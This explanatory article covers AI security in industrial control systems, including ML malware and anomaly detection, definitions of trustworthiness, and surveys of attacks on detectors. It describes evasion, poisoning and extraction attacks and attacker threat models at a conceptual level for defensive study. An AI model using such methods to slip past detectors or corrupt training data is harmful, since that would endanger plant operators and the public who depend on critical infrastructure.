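# Trustworthy AI in Cyber-Physical Systems: How Surveys of AI Security for Malware and Critical Infrastructure Define the Problem

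## Where is AI used in cyber-physical systems, and what can malware do there?

In a cyber-physical system (CPS), computers, networks and a physical process act on one another through sensors and actuators. Examples include power grids, waterworks, refineries and railways. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) used in offices. An industrial control system (ICS) is OT that runs an industrial process, and consists of controllers, networks and operator stations.

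Security teams use machine learning in cyber-physical systems to recognise intrusions and malicious software (malware). Plant engineers use it to spot failing equipment, advise operators and, in some cases, control the process. In both uses, people come to depend on a model's output, and an attacker who can change that output may be able to cause physical effects. Researchers working on trustworthy AI in these systems study when such dependence is justified.

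### How a plant controls itself

A water-treatment plant might draw water from a river, filter it, add chlorine and pump it to a storage tank above a town. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, here the water level in the tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the level the engineers want, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out the command. The water rises, the sensor sends a new value, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, and in normal operation the loop runs without human intervention.

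The controller in such a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that stores a control program and runs it repeatedly. A supervisory system oversees the PLCs. A plant with distant pumping stations would use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which collects readings from remote sites, displays them in a control room and lets operators send back new set points. A distributed control system can do the same job on a single site. Operators work at a screen called the human-machine interface, engineers load new PLC programs from an engineering workstation, and a database called the historian stores past readings.

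Hazardous processes may have one more layer, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and is there only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. If the imaginary plant stored chlorine as a gas, it could close the supply line after a leak. Engineers often keep the safety system independent of the ordinary controllers so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

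The Purdue model is a common way to map these systems. Sensors and actuators form Level 0, PLCs Level 1, the local supervisory system Level 2, and site-wide functions such as the historian Level 3. Levels 4 and 5 hold the business network, including billing and email. The border between IT and OT runs between Levels 3 and 4, and a well-designed plant puts firewalls and a buffer network there. This border was sharper when OT ran on isolated networks with proprietary protocols. According to NIST, low-cost standard networking and ordinary operating systems have replaced much of that older technology. The change made remote maintenance easier, but it also made it easier for malware to spread from an office to a control room.

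### Safety and availability first

Office security teams worry mainly about the confidentiality and integrity of data. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process, and NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Availability also ranks high because restarting a device can disrupt the physical process. Restarting an office computer takes a few minutes, but restarting a controller during chlorine dosing interrupts drinking water treatment. Plants therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead.

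This hinders patching most. The vendor and the plant must both test an update, and the plant must then wait for a planned outage to install it. OT components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for typical IT equipment, so many run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Some controllers lack the memory or computing power for added security software, and some service contracts forbid it.

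Several accidents on NIST's list came from maintenance or security work that would have been routine in an office:

- Someone ran a ping sweep, a simple scan that asks every address on a network to answer, on a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm left standby and swung through about 180 degrees. A similar sweep at a chip factory hung a control system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers.
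- NASA staff patched a component that controlled a large engineering oven. The patch and the reboot stopped the oven and led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. Because the reboot also interfered with the alarm, the fire burned for 3.5 hours before anyone discovered it.
- At the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia, in 2008, an update to a single Windows computer reset data on the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours.

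These selected cases don't show how often such incidents happen, but they explain why plant engineers distrust software that scans, updates or restarts by itself. Antivirus software does all three to some extent. NIST cites tests in which manual scans and signature updates took up enough processor time to threaten time-critical control. It advises protecting general-purpose machines, such as engineering workstations and historians, much like office computers, and following the vendor's recommendations for PLCs and other specialised equipment. A malware detector for the water plant would therefore run mostly on the computers around the process, and rarely on the controllers.

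### Malware and physical processes

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), came to light in July 2010. It spread indiscriminately among Windows computers, but its payload targeted only SCADA systems that ran particular industrial processes. NIST lists the case under Iranian centrifuges. Detecting Stuxnet on a Windows machine was therefore a separate problem from detecting its effect on an industrial process, and the two could be handled by different kinds of detector.

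In the second case, in 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical facility in Saudi Arabia, the plant's last line of defence. When the system's three redundant processors detected a mismatch in their code, it shut the process down safely, as a safety system should when in doubt. A simple comparison between processors triggered the shutdown, and no machine learning was necessary. Disabling such a system may cause no immediate harm, but it leaves the plant unprotected if an unsafe condition arises later, whether the attacker creates it or a pump fails.

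Malware can stop a physical process without touching OT. The ransomware that hit Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 encrypted the company's IT systems, and the company then shut down more than 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline to contain the damage. At the time of publication, NIST knew of no evidence that the ransomware had directly affected OT. Attackers can also disrupt a physical process with no evident use of malware. Over two months in 2000, a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, reportedly used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of a sewage system on as many as 46 occasions. He released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks. A program that monitored the pumping stations might have detected something wrong, but scanning files for malware would have been of little use.

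### Three jobs for AI

**Detecting malware on the computers around the plant.** A malware detector classifies software as malicious or benign. In the water plant, it might scan every file that a contractor copies to the engineering workstation. If it misses a malicious file, the attacker gains a foothold on a machine that engineers use to reprogram PLCs. That is serious, but the attacker must still get past other barriers before affecting the water. If a false alarm leads the detector to quarantine a legitimate component of the operators' display, they lose their view of the process. NIST warns that malware protection installed without enough testing can also block necessary control actions.

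**Detecting anomalies in network traffic or process readings.** An anomaly detector models normal behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it. Examples of anomalies are a laptop sending commands to a PLC for the first time, or a tank level rising while the inlet valve is shut. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveys 101 studies and sorts the detection methods into three layers by data source. The physical layer covers sensor and actuator data, the control layer covers process data carried by industrial protocols, and the application layer covers logs, aggregated data and network information outside the control loop.

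An anomaly alarm gives operators less information than a malware alarm. A tank may be overfilling because of an attacker, a stuck valve or a broken sensor, and somebody has to find out which. If the detector misses an anomaly, physical harm may already be under way, because the readings it monitors come from the process itself. If it raises too many alarms, operators lose time and attention. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries, lists distraction, unnecessary downtime and safety incidents as possible results of alarm errors. An unstaffed remote pumping station needs an earlier alarm than a control room does, because a technician must first drive there.

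**Perceiving or deciding inside the control loop.** Suppose a camera model estimates how cloudy the filtered water is, and a second model sets the chlorine dose from that estimate. The first model's output serves as a measurement and the second's as a command. A wrong estimate changes the dose directly, rather than raising an alarm that a person could dismiss, and only a separate check or the safety system can limit the effect. A correct output can also fail if it arrives late. CISA cautions that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

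Many uses of AI fall between raising an alarm and issuing a command. For example, a model may read historian data and recommend replacing a pump, leaving the decision to a person who may have stopped checking its recommendations. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Most of the agency's plant-floor examples are monitoring or advisory uses. At the PLC level, it mentions lightweight models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how widespread AI control is. CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keeping a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. It also says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "almost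 certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

### From a file to an alarm

Older antivirus programs looked for signatures, patterns taken from malware that analysts had already seen. Machine learning replaces these hand-made patterns with statistical ones. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides machine learning detection into four stages. Developers collect files known to be malicious or benign, extract features (numbers or categories that describe each file), train a model on those features, and deploy the model to judge unknown files.

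Features come from two kinds of analysis. Static analysis examines a file's structure and code without running it. It can extract the permissions a program requests, the text strings it contains, the functions it may call, or the raw bytes. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records its behaviour, such as suspicious function calls or cryptographic operations. For a supposed driver update on the engineering workstation, static analysis might reveal that the file contains encryption code, and dynamic analysis might show it encrypting the engineers' project files. Static analysis is faster and safer, and He and colleagues find that most detectors use it. Hybrid analysis combines the two but requires more resources.

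The model, called a classifier, turns the features into a score. In a simple linear classifier each feature *x* has a weight *w* that training has set, and the score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where *b* is a constant. The detector raises an alarm when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. With invented numbers, let "encrypts many files" have weight 2, "deletes old copies" weight 3 and "carries a known vendor's signature" weight −4, and let *b* be zero. Ransomware with the first two features scores 5. A vendor's backup tool with all three scores 1. A threshold of 2 separates them, and a threshold of 1 would flag both. Neural networks compute the score in a more complicated way, but the last step is the same, and the people who run the detector can usually move the threshold without retraining anything.

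How good a threshold is depends on two kinds of error. Suppose that the water plant tests a detector on 1,000 files, of which 100 are malware:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign files | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real malware that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 108, or about 83%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 97.2%. That figure makes the detector look better than it is, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90% on the same files.

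Lowering the threshold reduces missed malware but increases false alarms. The detector might then catch 96 of the 100 malicious files but flag 63 of the benign ones, which raises the detection rate to 96% and the false positive rate to 7%, and cuts precision to about 60%. Precision also falls when malware is rarer among the files, even if the detector does not change. The same three measures apply to anomaly detectors, which classify stretches of time or network messages instead of files. He and colleagues treat both errors as security failures, with many missed samples damaging the integrity of the detection results and many false alarms damaging their availability. False alarms are therefore a serious problem for a plant that puts availability first.

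An attacker can also work on the model itself. Kim and colleagues distinguish three types of attack, largely by when they occur:

- An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it, as when the author of the ransomware above changes the file until its score drops below the threshold.
- A poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, for instance that a dangerous chlorine level is normal.
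- An extraction attack queries a model repeatedly in order to copy it or learn its properties, which can prepare a later evasion attack.

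## What does it mean for such a system to be trustworthy?

A system is trustworthy if it has properties that justify relying on it and there is evidence for those properties. An operator trusts a malware detector when they rely on it to keep malware off the engineering workstation, whether their reasons are good or bad. Operators may trust a detector that misses most malware because it rarely raises an alarm, and they may switch off a good one after a week of false alarms. A clearer display can make people more confident in a model without making it more trustworthy.

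Engineers and standards bodies have defined trustworthiness, or something close to it, in several ways. The three definitions that matter most for cyber-physical systems differ in what they include.

### Dependability

The oldest of the three comes from research on fault-tolerant computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust, and trust as "accepted dependence". Its second definition of dependability, which is easier to test, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. By that standard, nobody can call the imaginary water plant dependable until someone has specified how many hours without water the town will accept and what error in the chlorine dose counts as severe.

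"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" divides dependability into five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. A pump that cuts out for one second in every minute is available about 98% of the time, but it is unreliable because its service is interrupted every minute. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and changes. The paper treats security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the last two of which are also attributes of dependability.

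They also describe how a fault leads to a failure. A fault, such as dirt on a lens, a programming mistake or a piece of malware, causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches the users of the service, the service has failed. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the larger system around it. For example, if the camera model at the water plant mistakes cloudy water for clear, the model's failure is at first only a fault in the plant, and a comparison with a second sensor can catch it before the chlorine dose changes. The plant can also fail when the model is right every time, for instance because the network delivers each estimate ten minutes late.

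### NIST's two frameworks

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in 2017 by a public working group that NIST convened, defines trustworthiness as the demonstrable likelihood that a system performs as designed under any set of conditions. It groups security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience under that heading. Reliability means predictable performance in expected conditions. Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected conditions and return to predictable performance, possibly at a lower level. The water plant is resilient in this sense if its PLCs keep the pumps running at a fixed rate after it loses its link to the control room.

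The word "demonstrable" makes evidence part of the definition, so a system that works well but that nobody has tested would not qualify. "Any set of conditions" is harder to satisfy because no test programme covers every condition, and in practice engineers have to fall back on something like the acceptable failure level of 2004. Grouping the five concerns is still useful because different people usually handle them, and a safety engineer's decision can undo a security team's work.

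NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers all kinds of AI, not only AI in cyber-physical systems. It describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity means the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics. Fairness would matter for a model that chose which districts lose power first in a shortage, though it may seem less relevant to one that controls a chlorine pump.

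Some of these properties belong to a model and others only to the plant around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models and defences against them, places robustness at the level of the model, safety at the level of the system, and governance at the level of the organisation. The last column of the table extends this division to the other properties by showing whether an engineer could test each one with the model alone.

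| Property | Dependability (2004) | CPS framework (2017) | AI framework (2023) | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Implied by "correct service" | Implied by "as designed" | Yes | Model, for a stated use |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly the model; continuous service needs the system |
| Availability | Yes | Under security | Under security | System |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | System |
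| Security | Yes, as a combination | Yes | Yes | Both: a model can resist altered inputs, but access control is outside it |
| Resilience | Not listed; fault tolerance is close | Yes | Yes | System |
| Maintainability | Yes | Not under trustworthiness | Not listed | System |
| Privacy | Only as confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Both: models and databases can each leak data |
| Explainability | No | No | Yes | Model, together with the people who read the explanation |
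| Accountability | Marginal | No | Yes | Organisation |
| Fairness | No | No | Yes | Model outputs and the way people use them |

Plants put safety and availability first, and both are properties of the system as a whole. A detector vendor can therefore supply evidence for only part of what the plant needs.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result from the opposite direction. It starts with governance requirements for ordinary digital AI and identifies which still apply to robots, vehicles and other physical machines. Of the 24 requirements it lists as illustrations, only two, dataset security and software auditing, carry over unchanged. Seventeen must be reformulated. Transparency, for example, has to cover decisions that a vehicle makes in real time from its sensor readings. The other five, including physical safety and hardware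 auditing, have no digital counterpart.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from SparkLab at Xspark AI and several universities, treats trustworthiness as a property of a whole deployed system, not of a model or benchmark score. A claim of trustworthiness therefore holds only for a particular configuration, environment and body of evidence. Parts that pass their tests separately may still fail together because their assumptions conflict, and redundant parts may share software or a power supply. If the water plant bought a second turbidity sensor that ran the same faulty software as the first, comparing their readings would catch very few errors.

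### NIST's 2026 concept note

None of the three definitions is specific to AI in critical infrastructure. NIST now plans a profile that adapts its AI framework to that field. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a short concept note dated 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline what the profile should contain. The note has the same main title as the framework it builds on.

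The note lists four needs as examples of the sector's stringent requirements:

- deterministic behaviour, in which the same input always produces the same output
- explainability
- graceful degradation, in which a system under stress loses some functions and keeps others
- fail-safe operation, in which a failure leaves the process in a safe state.

Sheh and Stanley add rigorous testing and robustness against attackers at every stage of an AI system's life. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial inputs and checks for changes that take the plant outside the conditions its developers verified. Another is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors.

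Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation are close to the older ideas of resilience and safety. Deterministic behaviour is new to the list. It helps engineers reproduce and investigate failures, but it doesn't make a model correct. A neural network with fixed weights can give the same wrong answer every time, and an attacker who finds an altered file that evades detection can expect it to do so again. The note sets no thresholds or test methods for any of the four.

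NIST also asks operators, vendors and researchers to send in use cases, governance problems peculiar to OT, relevant standards, and existing policies that need reinterpretation for AI. It evidently doesn't regard the vocabulary as settled, since it asks about common sources of "confusion, contradiction, and ambiguity" and lists harmonising definitions first among the ways the profile is meant to apply the AI framework.

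It is unclear whether a public draft has followed the concept note. NIST's announcement page, *Concept Note*, offers the note and a mailing list but mentions no draft. However, the page was last updated on 7 April 2026, the same day as the note, so it can't show whether a draft has appeared since. The note itself gives operators a list of topics, but nothing they could test a product against.

### How recent surveys use the words

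Surveys of AI security use "trustworthy" and "robust" for overlapping sets of properties, and they don't measure every property they include. *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review from the State University of New York at Canton, draws on 115 sources about intrusion detection, malware, phishing and related tasks. It defines trustworthiness as an umbrella term for robustness, privacy, explainability and adaptation to change. It later adds the integrity of training data, the quality of a model's confidence scores, and security throughout the system's life. Neither list includes physical safety. That may be reasonable for office security software, but plant operators who adopted the definition would leave out the property they care about most.

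The reviewers ran no detectors themselves but recorded which topics their sources emphasise, and one source could count under several topics. For malware and vulnerability analysis, they counted eight sources that emphasise robustness, four that emphasise explainability, three that emphasise drift or calibration and two that emphasise privacy. They had no complete record of how they had screened the literature, so these counts describe their own bibliography and can't show how common each topic is in the field. Their qualitative finding that most studies evaluate only one or two of these properties is more useful. A model that resists attack may still leak private data, and a model with good explanations may still be overconfident.

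A detector is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, and overconfident when its confidence is higher. If it flags 50 files with 90% confidence in each, about 45 of them should be malware. If only 30 are, operators who investigate the most confident alarms first will waste much of their time. According to the reviewers, many studies still underreport calibration. They also complain that many studies explain a verdict by plotting the features that contributed most to it, without testing whether the plot helps analysts recognise false alarms. Such a plot could increase analysts' trust without making the detector more trustworthy.

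The review's checklist gives a study up to two points on each of seven principles, such as using a realistic dataset, testing on later data and publishing code. A study could earn all 14 points without testing against an attacker or explaining any verdict. The checklist is a sensible measure of how credible an evaluation is, but it covers much less than the review's definition of trustworthiness.

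Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026), in *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, put much of the same content under the word "robustness". For them it covers resistance to attackers, stability over time, explainability and deployability, meaning whether a detector is practical to run. They propose an evaluation protocol in five parts, and the first four produce measurements:

1. Researchers test the detector on files that are newer than its training files.
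2. They report its detection rate at a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%.
3. They report precision and recall across a range of thresholds, to allow for unequal numbers of malicious and benign files.
4. Where possible, they test it separately on malware that is packed or otherwise evasive.

The fifth part is a checklist of practical matters, including speed, the number of false alarms people can handle, the update schedule, explanations and privacy. The protocol measures stability over time and resistance to evasion, but it covers explainability and most of deployability only as checklist items. It includes no test for whether an explanation is good. Huynh and colleagues claim that EMBER2024, a public malware dataset, satisfies all five parts "out of the box". But by their own account, the fifth part requires a practitioner to write down targets for a particular deployment, and no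 dataset can supply those.

Tekeste and colleagues use "robustness" much more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to keep its outputs correct when an attacker alters the inputs within a stated threat model. They exclude natural changes in the data. If a detector gradually got worse because ordinary software and malware had both changed since its training, it would do badly in the first part of Huynh and colleagues' protocol, but Tekeste and colleagues would not count the decline as a loss of robustness. The narrow sense makes results easier to compare because researchers must state what the attacker can do. The broad sense is more useful for a plant, since missed malware does the same damage whatever caused the miss.

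The main measures that Tekeste and colleagues summarise all concern robustness in the narrow sense. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that fool the model. Robust accuracy is the share of verdicts that stay correct under attack. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts only correct verdicts that are mathematically proven not to change when the input is altered within stated limits.

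The same attack can seem mild or severe depending on the measure. In the earlier example, a detector caught 90 of 100 malicious files and cleared 882 of 900 benign ones, for an accuracy of 97.2%. If an attacker can disguise 60 of the 90 files it caught, the attack success rate on those files is 60/90, or 67%, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 30%. Robust accuracy falls only to (972 − 60)/1,000, or 91.2%, because 900 of the 1,000 files are benign and the attacker has no reason to alter them.

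In their survey's definition of safety, Tekeste and colleagues give as examples training on human feedback, a common way to shape how chatbots behave, and runtime guardrails. A physical interlock on a chlorine line would be closer to what plant operators mean by safety. For governance, they map attacks and defences to documents such as NIST's AI framework, European law and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The mapping is useful for finding which document calls for evidence of robustness. As they point out, though, governance provides no direct technical assurance, and an organisation with well-documented procedures may still run a weak model. They also acknowledge that research on images and language has largely shaped their taxonomy, so it is a less certain guide to industrial plants.

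### When one property costs another

Some conflicts between properties arise inside a model. Huynh and colleagues report that training a detector on altered malware makes it harder to evade but moderately reduces its accuracy on ordinary files. *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Cybersecurity* describes a similar tradeoff for differential privacy, which protects privacy by mathematically limiting the influence of any one training record but makes the model less useful. Developers can measure both effects before delivery, but other conflicts appear only when engineers connect the model to a plant.

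Suppose that the engineers at the water plant wire an anomaly detector to the controls, so that dosing and pumping stop whenever traffic to a PLC looks suspicious. If an attacker has taken over the engineering workstation, the stop prevents false commands from reaching the town's water. That is a gain in security, and specifically in integrity. The cost is in availability. With invented numbers, let the detector check the traffic once a minute with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ceiling that Huynh and colleagues set for malware detectors. A false alarm then occurs after 1,000 minutes of operation on average. If staff need 120 minutes to investigate and restart, and real attacks are rare enough to ignore here,

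availability = 1,000 / (1,000 + 120) ≈ 89%

and the plant stops about 470 times a year.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a stop is justified. Let *p* be the share of stops that respond to a real attack, *H* the harm that a justified stop prevents, and *C* the harm that an unjustified stop causes. Automatic stopping pays on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If a real attack happens once every ten years and the detector always catches it, *p* is about 0.1/470, or 0.02%. If an unjustified stop cuts off the water for two hours, a justified one would have to prevent the equivalent of about 9,400 hours without water, which is more than a year. If a much better detector raised only one false alarm a year, the figure would be 20 hours, and the engineers might reasonably choose the automatic stop.

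This arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that false alarms tend to cluster, or that a full tank can cover a short stop. Hours of lost supply are also a poor measure of the harm from an attack that could poison people. Safety can be a reason either to shut down or to keep running. Closing a leaking chlorine line protects the staff, but a long loss of water endangers hospital patients and hampers firefighters. The Hatch nuclear plant lost 48 hours of operation because its safety systems responded to missing data as designed.

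Stopping can be unsafe for other machines too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, where an immediate stop can be hazardous. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a driverless taxi in San Francisco should have stayed still. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner started to pull over, dragging a pedestrian across a street. These cases come from robotics, but they suggest that engineers have to work out the safe state for each situation, and that they can learn little about the state of the process from suspicious network traffic alone.

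An attacker can also exploit the automatic stop. Someone who learns what triggers the detector can send that kind of traffic and make the plant shut down, without getting a malicious command to a PLC. Availability is part of security in the 2004 definition, so the automatic stop would damage security as well as the water supply.

The engineers could choose a milder response, in which an alarm blocks new commands from the workstation while the PLCs continue with the last approved set points. The independent safety system would stop the process only if a physical reading crossed its limit. This protects the commands and keeps the water running, but the old settings may become wrong if a storm muddies the river. The detector's test results include none of the factors that determine how long the plant can safely run on the old settings: the size of the tank, how quickly an operator can take over,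 and how soon a wrong dose becomes dangerous.

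## How do the surveys define the security problem?

Surveys of AI security define the problem in terms of the AI model, which gives a wrong answer after an attacker changes something. They therefore rarely cover how long a plant can safely run on old settings, which is a question for its engineers. The surveys differ on which attackers to consider, which wrong answers count as failures, and how to measure an attack's success. Most of these choices belong to the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

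Of the five surveys compared here, three concern malware detectors and two concern cyber-physical systems.

### Malware detectors

Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, set the narrowest scope. They reviewed only attacks that produce a working malicious program, and compared 11 of them. Many published attacks stop in the feature space, the set of numbers a model takes as input. The attacker finds numbers that would get past the detector but still has to build a file that produces them, a step that takes place in the problem space of real programs. Many different files can share the same features, and a file that matches may crash or no longer work as malware. Park and Yener therefore don't regard evasive numbers as an immediate threat until they are turned into a working program.

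The 11 attacks fall into two groups by method. In five, the attacker calculates which change would mislead the model most and looks for an edit that comes close to it. In the other six, the attacker starts from edits to the program and keeps those that help. Researchers had tested all 11 on detectors that use static features, but only three on detectors that use dynamic features and one on commercial antivirus products. Even in this selection, one attack broke some Windows programs that used the file format in unusual ways.

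In *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) collected evasion attacks published from 2013 to 2021 and grouped them by target: Windows, Android, PDF, Linux and hardware-based detection. They left out poisoning because researchers generally consider it unlikely that an attacker can reach the training data, and because they judged evasion, which had more published work to review, to be the greater practical risk.

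Their threat model has four parts. The attack surface is the point where the attacker intervenes, for example during training or after deployment. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model. Capability is what the attacker can do, such as adding or modifying data or, in the extreme case, changing the model's settings. The goal may be to cause a particular wrong label, to cause any wrong label, or only to lower the model's confidence in the right one.

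All these goals concern the model's output, and some matter little to a plant. If an attacker alters ransomware until a classifier labels it as spyware, the attack has succeeded. But the file is still classified as malicious, so the water plant's engineering workstation would presumably still block it.

He and colleagues object to sorting attacks by threat model at all. In practice, they argue, several attackers may target one detector at the same time, and a single attacker may have several aims. They take the developer's point of view and follow the detector through its four stages, from collecting files to deployment. They assign each attack to the stage that it contaminates first, since developers prefer to remove a risk where it enters. They then ask how an attacker could violate confidentiality, integrity or availability in each component and in the final verdicts:

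| | Training files | Feature extractor | Model | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Files leak | Extraction method leaks | Model leaks | – |
| Integrity | Attacker poisons the files | Attacker disguises features | Attacker hijacks the model | Missed malware |
| Availability | Attacker corrupts the files | Attacker blocks the analysis | – | False alarms |

The verdicts have no confidentiality risk because the user usually receives them anyway. He and colleagues know of no risk to the model's availability beyond ordinary attacks that overload a server.

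The grid is useful mainly for showing which areas have few studies. He et al. list 59 representative works, 33 on attacks and 26 on defences. Six of the works concern file collection, 15 feature extraction, 13 training and 25 deployment. All six on file collection are attacks, and all 13 on training are defences. Only one of the 59 concerns model theft. None of the defences had been tested on a real-world system, although some of the attacks had.

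Aryal and colleagues set poisoning aside as unlikely, but He and colleagues take it seriously because people outside the company can influence some of the labels. Their example is VirusTotal, which runs submitted files through many antivirus engines and lets users vote on whether a file is malicious. To know which view fits the water plant, its operators would have to ask the vendor where it gets its training files and labels.

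### Cyber-physical systems

*Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) also covers only evasion, but in a different setting. It includes attacks on both sensor and actuator readings and network traffic. Earlier surveys had usually treated the two separately, although a manipulated sensor can feed misleading data into the network, and an attack on the network can affect the physical side.

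Their taxonomy describes an attack by six properties: the attacker's knowledge, proximity, strategy, goal, perceptibility and source. Proximity separates insiders, who have legitimate access to the plant, from outsiders, who must first break in. Strategy separates attacks that use the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes, from those that don't. The taxonomy also includes the size of the alteration and the number of features or devices the attacker has to compromise. These two quantities help a plant engineer rank threats. For example, an attack that needs control of one level sensor is more pressing than one that needs control of 20 sensors at different sites.

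Kim and colleagues sort their 101 studies by plant layer and type of attack. The boundary between the control layer and the application layer is often unclear, so they place each model by where its data come from and where its decisions take effect. For example, a model that reads live control data and directly affects commands belongs to the control layer. They wanted to cover both the benefits of industrial AI and the attacks on it because they thought earlier surveys had mostly stressed the benefits.

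The table compares the five surveys.

| Survey | Scope | Attacker's knowledge | Main categories | Measure of success | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Yener | 11 attacks that produce working malware | Full, partial or none | Method of attack; edits to bytes or to code | Evasion with the malicious function intact | Poisoning; defences, except as future work |
| Aryal and colleagues | Evasion of malware detectors, 2013–2021 | Full, or inputs and outputs only | File type; for Windows, also the algorithm | Mostly evasion rate, which they criticise | Poisoning; most work on defences |
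| He and colleagues | 59 works on attacks and defences | Perfect, limited or zero | Stage of the detector's life; confidentiality, integrity and availability | Attack success and detection rates in their own experiments | Industrial settings; physical effects |
| Wang and colleagues | Evasion and defences in cyber-physical systems, mainly 2018 to March 2023 | Partial or none for attacks; any level for defences | Six properties of the attack | Evasion, with the size of the alteration and the number of features changed | Attacks with full knowledge; poisoning; radio signals |
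| Kim and colleagues | 101 studies of detection and of attacks on industrial AI, 2017–2026 | Not a main category | Plant layer; poisoning, evasion or extraction | Accuracy, F1 score, attack success rate | Papers that are not open access or not in English |

### What the attacker knows

Researchers commonly call an attack "white box" if the attacker knows everything about the model and "black box" if the attacker knows almost nothing. The surveys use "black box" for quite different attackers. Park and Yener, and Aryal and colleagues, use it for an attacker who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The survey by He and colleagues refers to "zero knowledge", where the attacker doesn't know the training data, the features or the classifier, and has only public information such as ordinary apps from a software market.

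Wang and colleagues allow the attacker much more knowledge. Their black-box attacker doesn't know the model but may hold part or all of the training data and know every feature. They justify this by assuming that the attacker is already inside the plant's network and can read and change its messages. That is plausible for the later stages of an attack on a water plant. However, He and colleagues would describe this attacker as having limited rather than zero knowledge.

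The surveys' labels can conflict even for a single attack. In 2020, Pierazzi et al. published an attack on Drebin, an Android malware detector. Park and Yener call it a black-box attack, but He et al. list it under perfect knowledge because the attacker uses the classifier's own weights to choose which features to add. Counting black-box attacks across the surveys would therefore mix different kinds of attack.

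Wang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks from their review because they consider it extremely rare for an attacker to know everything about a model in a modern cyber-physical system. Aryal and colleagues make a similar criticism of malware research. Most attacks in their survey are white box, but they point out that no antivirus company is likely to reveal its algorithms and settings.

The case for including such attacks rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The paper by He and colleagues cites it to defend strong assumptions about the attacker, which show the defender's worst case. Wang and colleagues also weaken their own argument for exclusion. They say that an insider, such as an employee or contractor, may know the model's type, architecture, parameters and training data, and they call an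 attack with this knowledge a white-box attack. The contractor who installed the water plant's anomaly detector could be such an insider. Wang and colleagues add that most white-box methods can work without full knowledge, since an altered input that fools one model often fools another. Excluding these attacks makes their review more typical of outside attackers, but it leaves out some attacks a plant would want to test against.

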